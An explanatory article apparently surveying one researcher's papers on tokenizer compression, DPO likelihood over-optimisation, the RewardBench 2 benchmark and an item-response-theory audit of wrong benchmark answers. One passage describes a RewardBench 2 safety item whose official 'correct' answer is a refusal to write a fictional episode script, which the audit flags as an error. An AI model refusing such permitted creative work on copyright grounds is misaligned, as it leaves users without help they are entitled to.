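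More compression can even hurt. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,300 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that the best level of compression falls as training compute grows. In their largest runs, a BPE tokenizer with 90% of its vocabulary disabled did slightly better than the full one (0.8466 versus 0.8479 bits per byte). This probably matters little for MinGram, which compresses English only about 0.9% better than BPE, but it is a reason not to pursue compression for the sake of model quality.

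In their experiments, doubling the compute for an ordinary BPE model, from 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²⁰ operations, lowered bits per byte by about 3%. At that rate, MinGram's 0.2% improvement is equivalent to very roughly 5% more training compute. If the improvement holds for large models, it would be useful for a change that requires almost no extra resources.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Length-MAX Tokenizer for Language Models* (2025), small models with a compression-oriented tokenizer averaged 41.3 on the language-understanding benchmark GLUE, against 36.6 with BPE. In *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean model, commercial tokenizers compressed English better, but the team's own tokenizers produced better models. Compression is useful even when it doesn't improve the model, because shorter sequences make training and use cheaper, as *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*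 (2025) notes.

Land has published the code, but no released language model appears to use SCRIPT or MinGram. Kim and Jung independently tested SCRIPT in their comparison, and *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) also splits text by writing system and keeps tokens from crossing character boundaries in some scripts. Nobody outside Land's collaborations appears to have tested MinGram yet.

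## Reward models and the benchmarks that test them

Land has also studied how language models learn from preference pairs and how to evaluate reward models. His earliest paper on the subject dates from October 2024. Zhengyan Shi of University College London led the study during an internship at Cohere, and Land and Bartolo were among the co-authors.

### When preferred answers become too likely

A direct alignment algorithm trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best-known one, Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. For each answer in a pair, it divides the answer's current probability by its probability in the frozen copy and takes the logarithm. If Δ is the preferred answer's figure minus the rejected answer's figure, the loss is

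−log σ(β × Δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β is a setting that the developers choose.

Training can lower this loss even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely as before and the rejected answer an eighth as likely, Δ rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Several teams, including the Llama 3.1 team, therefore added a loss term that keeps preferred answers likely.

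Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether preferred answers need to stay likely. They trained Command R models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two similar algorithms with six settings each. The models answered 433 prompts. A reward model scored each answer and one from a competitor such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they used the gap between the scores to estimate the answer's chance of winning.

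Making preferred answers more likely did not reliably improve the output and sometimes made it worse. Widening the gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers did not reliably help either, and the best results usually came from the middle of the range. Models that gave preferred answers a higher probability recalled facts better on two sets of trivia questions, while those that gave them a slightly lower probability wrote more varied text, which probably helped on open-ended prompts.

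Too much variety also does harm, and the team found two warning signs in the model's ten most likely next tokens. With DPO, the entropy over these tokens first rises, as probability spreads across more alternatives, and then starts to fall. By then the tokens of preferred answers have become less likely than their alternatives, and the chance of winning often peaks at about the same point. The second sign, which appeared with an algorithm based on hinge loss, is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and may switch to another language. Developers could monitor both measures and stop training when either starts to fall.

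Both models came from one family, and the main results depend on scores from a closed reward model. If that model scores varied writing higher, the measured benefit of lower likelihood may partly reflect that bias. The team trusted the reward model because it ranked first on RewardBench, but Land's next paper on preferences gave reasons to be careful with such rankings.

### RewardBench 2

The original benchmark, Ai2's *RewardBench*, gives a reward model a point whenever it scores the better of two answers higher, so guessing gets 50%. It also reuses prompts from tests that developers run on finished language models, which makes it harder to show that a good score predicts anything new.

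Malik and colleagues presented its June 2025 successor at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Land is the third author, but the paper and its appendices don't describe each author's contribution.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

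| Domain | Prompts | What counts as right | How the team decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Small programs checked the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Correct solution | Majority vote of models, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request it shouldn't fulfil | A language model applied written rules; people checked about half |
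| Focus | 495 | Stays on topic | Wrong answers came from subtly altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Manual check |

The Ties domain is for questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above "beige". If it scores them 5.0, 4.6 and 1.0, it does well, because the two correct answers are 0.4 apart and at least 3.6 above the wrong one. If it scores them 5.0, 2.0 and 1.5, the order is still right, but the model loses credit because the gap between red and green (3.0) is much larger than the gap between green and beige (0.5).

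Models scored about 20 points lower on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues than on the first version. The best existing model in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 77.2%, and most leading models got less than half of the precise-instruction items right. Scores have probably risen since. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, lists a top score of 92.1% but doesn't name the model, so the figure is hard to check. An undated Stanford database entry covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

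### What a high score predicts

A reward model's benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how well the model works in practice. One use of reward models is best-of-N sampling, which means picking the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had a small model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, then used 113 reward models to choose among them. The correlation between the average RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

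They deliberately used a weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that it hardly mattered which one the reward model chose, so the results no longer separated good reward models from bad ones. The 0.87 figure may therefore not hold for today's much stronger models on the same tests.

Reinforcement learning was a different matter. Here the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The team trained Tulu 3 8B SFT this way with 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. These are four of the results:

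| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | After reinforcement learning | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

The reward models in the top two rows differ by 18 points on the benchmark, but the language models trained with them score almost the same. Very bad reward models did lower the language model's score, and the worst, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark, brought it down to 38.0. Above about 50 on the benchmark, however, a higher score made no clear difference.

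The reward model in the last row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and was the best at picking answers, yet training with it barely improved the language model, probably because it came from a different model than the one being trained. A difference in post-training alone was apparently enough to cause this, since Tulu and Llama Instruct share a Llama base model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts, as in the third row.

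Malik and colleagues don't establish why origin matters so much. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model only chooses among existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model keeps changing to raise its score, so it can drift towards text that an unfamiliar reward model scores incorrectly. That would fit the results, but only three of the 17 reward models came from Llama Instruct, and the experiments trained only one language model. The team advises applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own model instead of using that reward model directly.

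### Finding wrong answers with item response theory

Even a benchmark that predicts the right things can contain wrong official answers. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Daniel Bikel, a colleague at Writer, looked for such errors in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The paper, released in May 2026 for EMNLP 2026, covers 20,986 items (questions with their candidate answers) and the responses of 114 models, six of them reward models.

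Their method comes from educational testing. If the best students in a class all miss a question that weaker students get "right", the answer key may be wrong. Item response theory (IRT) puts this into numbers by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the four-parameter version, a model of ability θ matches the official answer with probability

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

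Here b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the probability changes around that difficulty. A very weak model matches the official answer with probability c, often by guessing. An arbitrarily strong model matches it with probability d, the ceiling, which should be close to 1 for a good item.

Land and Bikel compare two explanations of each item's results. With a ceiling of 1, stronger models increasingly agree with the official answer. With a ceiling of 0, they increasingly reject it. If a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5, the chances of matching are:

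| | Weak model (θ = −2) | Strong model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 1 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Ceiling 0 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

Suppose the weak model matches the official answer and the strong one doesn't. Under ceiling 1, these two results have probabilities of 0.56 and 0.06, and their logarithms average −1.70. Under ceiling 0, the probabilities are 0.44 and 0.94, and their logarithms average −0.44. Ceiling 0 fits better by about 1.26, so the item is suspicious.

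The real method compares both explanations at their best fit by refitting a, b and c under each ceiling, and it averages over all the models that responded. This makes the differences much smaller. One clear error, an official answer with a JavaScript function that should return two numbers but returns only one, scored 0.385.

Estimating d directly and looking for low values is less reliable, because the estimates cluster at the extremes, with 12,357 of the 19,164 fitted items above 0.999, and the fitting can get stuck on a poor solution. For one wrong RewardBench 2 item, direct estimation gave a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, while the two-ceiling comparison flagged the item.

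To measure precision, Land and Bikel needed to know which official answers were wrong. Checking some 20,000 by hand was impractical, so they had GPT-5.4 decide after reading other models' arguments for both sides. Excluding items where it considered both answers acceptable, GPT-5.4 judged the official answer wrong in 95% of the 200 most suspicious items. The simpler method of counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the official answer reached 91.5%.

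That is a difference of about seven items in 200, so disagreement among strong models already provides most of the information. The advantage also depends on having many models. With only seven, simple disagreement did better (75% against 71% in the top 100). The IRT method becomes less precise further down the list. Of all 874 items it flagged, 81% were wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others.

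In an earlier audit, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues looked for items whose results correlate poorly with the rest of the test. Human experts confirmed problems in up to 84% of the flagged items. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks differ and Truong and colleagues had people make the final decision.

### Where the errors come from

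The most common source of error is a mechanical rule for deciding which answer is better. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a very short "good" answer with a long, well-formatted "bad" one to test whether a reward model favors style over content. Some of the short answers are too short to be useful. For a prompt requesting a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the "good" answer only restates the task in a sentence, while the "bad" one contains a working program. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the items in that part of RM-Bench.

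Other errors come from older benchmarks. One question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The official answer is 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options in the multiple-choice version. The third group consists of items with no single best answer, such as a choice between two environmental slogans or a maths question with the same answer listed twice.

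RewardBench 2, Land's own benchmark, also has errors. The method flagged about 10% of the items it analysed, from 7% in Safety to 21% in precise instructions. The audit did not cover Ties. In one Safety item, a user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The official answer is a refusal on copyright grounds, while a rejected answer gives the scene outline.

The true error rate is probably below 10%. Land and Bikel checked the 63 most suspicious RewardBench 2 items by hand, and only about half of the 20 from Factuality had a real factual or formatting error. Such errors hardly affected the comparison of models when they scored 77%. If the best models now score above 90%, wrong official answers could account for a good part of the items they still miss.

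### The Skywork anomaly

A reward model that judges answers on their merits should often disagree with an official answer that is wrong. Five of the six models in the audit roughly did so, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the wrong answers detected in preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It did not show this tendency on factual multiple-choice questions.

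Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. The model's 40 million training pairs come from public preference data, which may accidentally include benchmark items or their sources. Or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, for example by generating training data that resembles them or by selecting the version that scored best. Skywork has not released the training data for V2, so outsiders can't check for overlap.

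The model could also have learned the same rule of thumb that produced the wrong labels, such as a preference for short answers, so the result is a reason to inspect the model's training but doesn't prove contamination. It still casts doubt on the model's rankings. Wizwand lists what appears to be the same model at the top of both the first RewardBench and RM-Bench, with scores of 97.8% and 96%.

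### How far to trust the audit

The weakest part of the audit is its reference judge, GPT-5.4. The method looks for items where strong models reject the official answer, and GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model, so its judgments will tend to agree with the method's results even where both are wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the ranking almost unchanged, but that doesn't rule out a bias that strong models share. Land and Bikel also inspected by hand every item with a score above 0.05, except those from the expert-written science test GPQA Diamond, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended official answers too readily. RM-Bench accounts for 374 of the 522 items they inspected, so the method's precision on other benchmarks is less certain.

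GPQA Diamond shows how the method can fail. Land and Bikel assumed the benchmark's answers were correct, but the method still flagged six of the 165 questions. On these, weak models apparently guess while strong models choose the same tempting wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a wrong official answer. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using the scores to decide which answers people should review, not to change answers automatically.

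*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the use of IRT's standard tools on AI benchmarks. These tools come from human testing, where many people answer few questions, whereas AI benchmarks test few models on many questions, and the models' abilities often form clusters. In 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable results when the set of models was small or unevenly distributed.

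The audit covers 114 models and more than 19,000 items, which is the kind of case they worry about. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) adds that estimating all abilities and item properties together by maximum likelihood gives inconsistent item estimates, because each extra model introduces another unknown ability. Land and Bikel's preliminary fit uses much the same method.

These are good reasons to be cautious about the estimated difficulty of a single item. They matter less for the list of suspicious items, because compiling it mainly requires knowing roughly which models are stronger. With half the models removed, precision in the top 100 fell only from 98% to 97%. The fitted model also predicted the responses Land and Bikel had held out more accurately than each item's average did, although it fitted worst on the parts of benchmarks with the most detected errors.

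The choice of models may be a bigger problem. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses six models at a time to flag items on which stronger models do unexpectedly badly. On GSM8K, it flagged 4% of the items with one family of models and 28% with a mixed group. Land and Bikel's panel is much larger and more varied, but its 114 models share training data and methods, so their results are not fully independent.

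Land and Bikel have published the flagged items and the models' responses, so maintainers of these benchmarks can add results from newer models and rerun the analysis without repeating the original tests.
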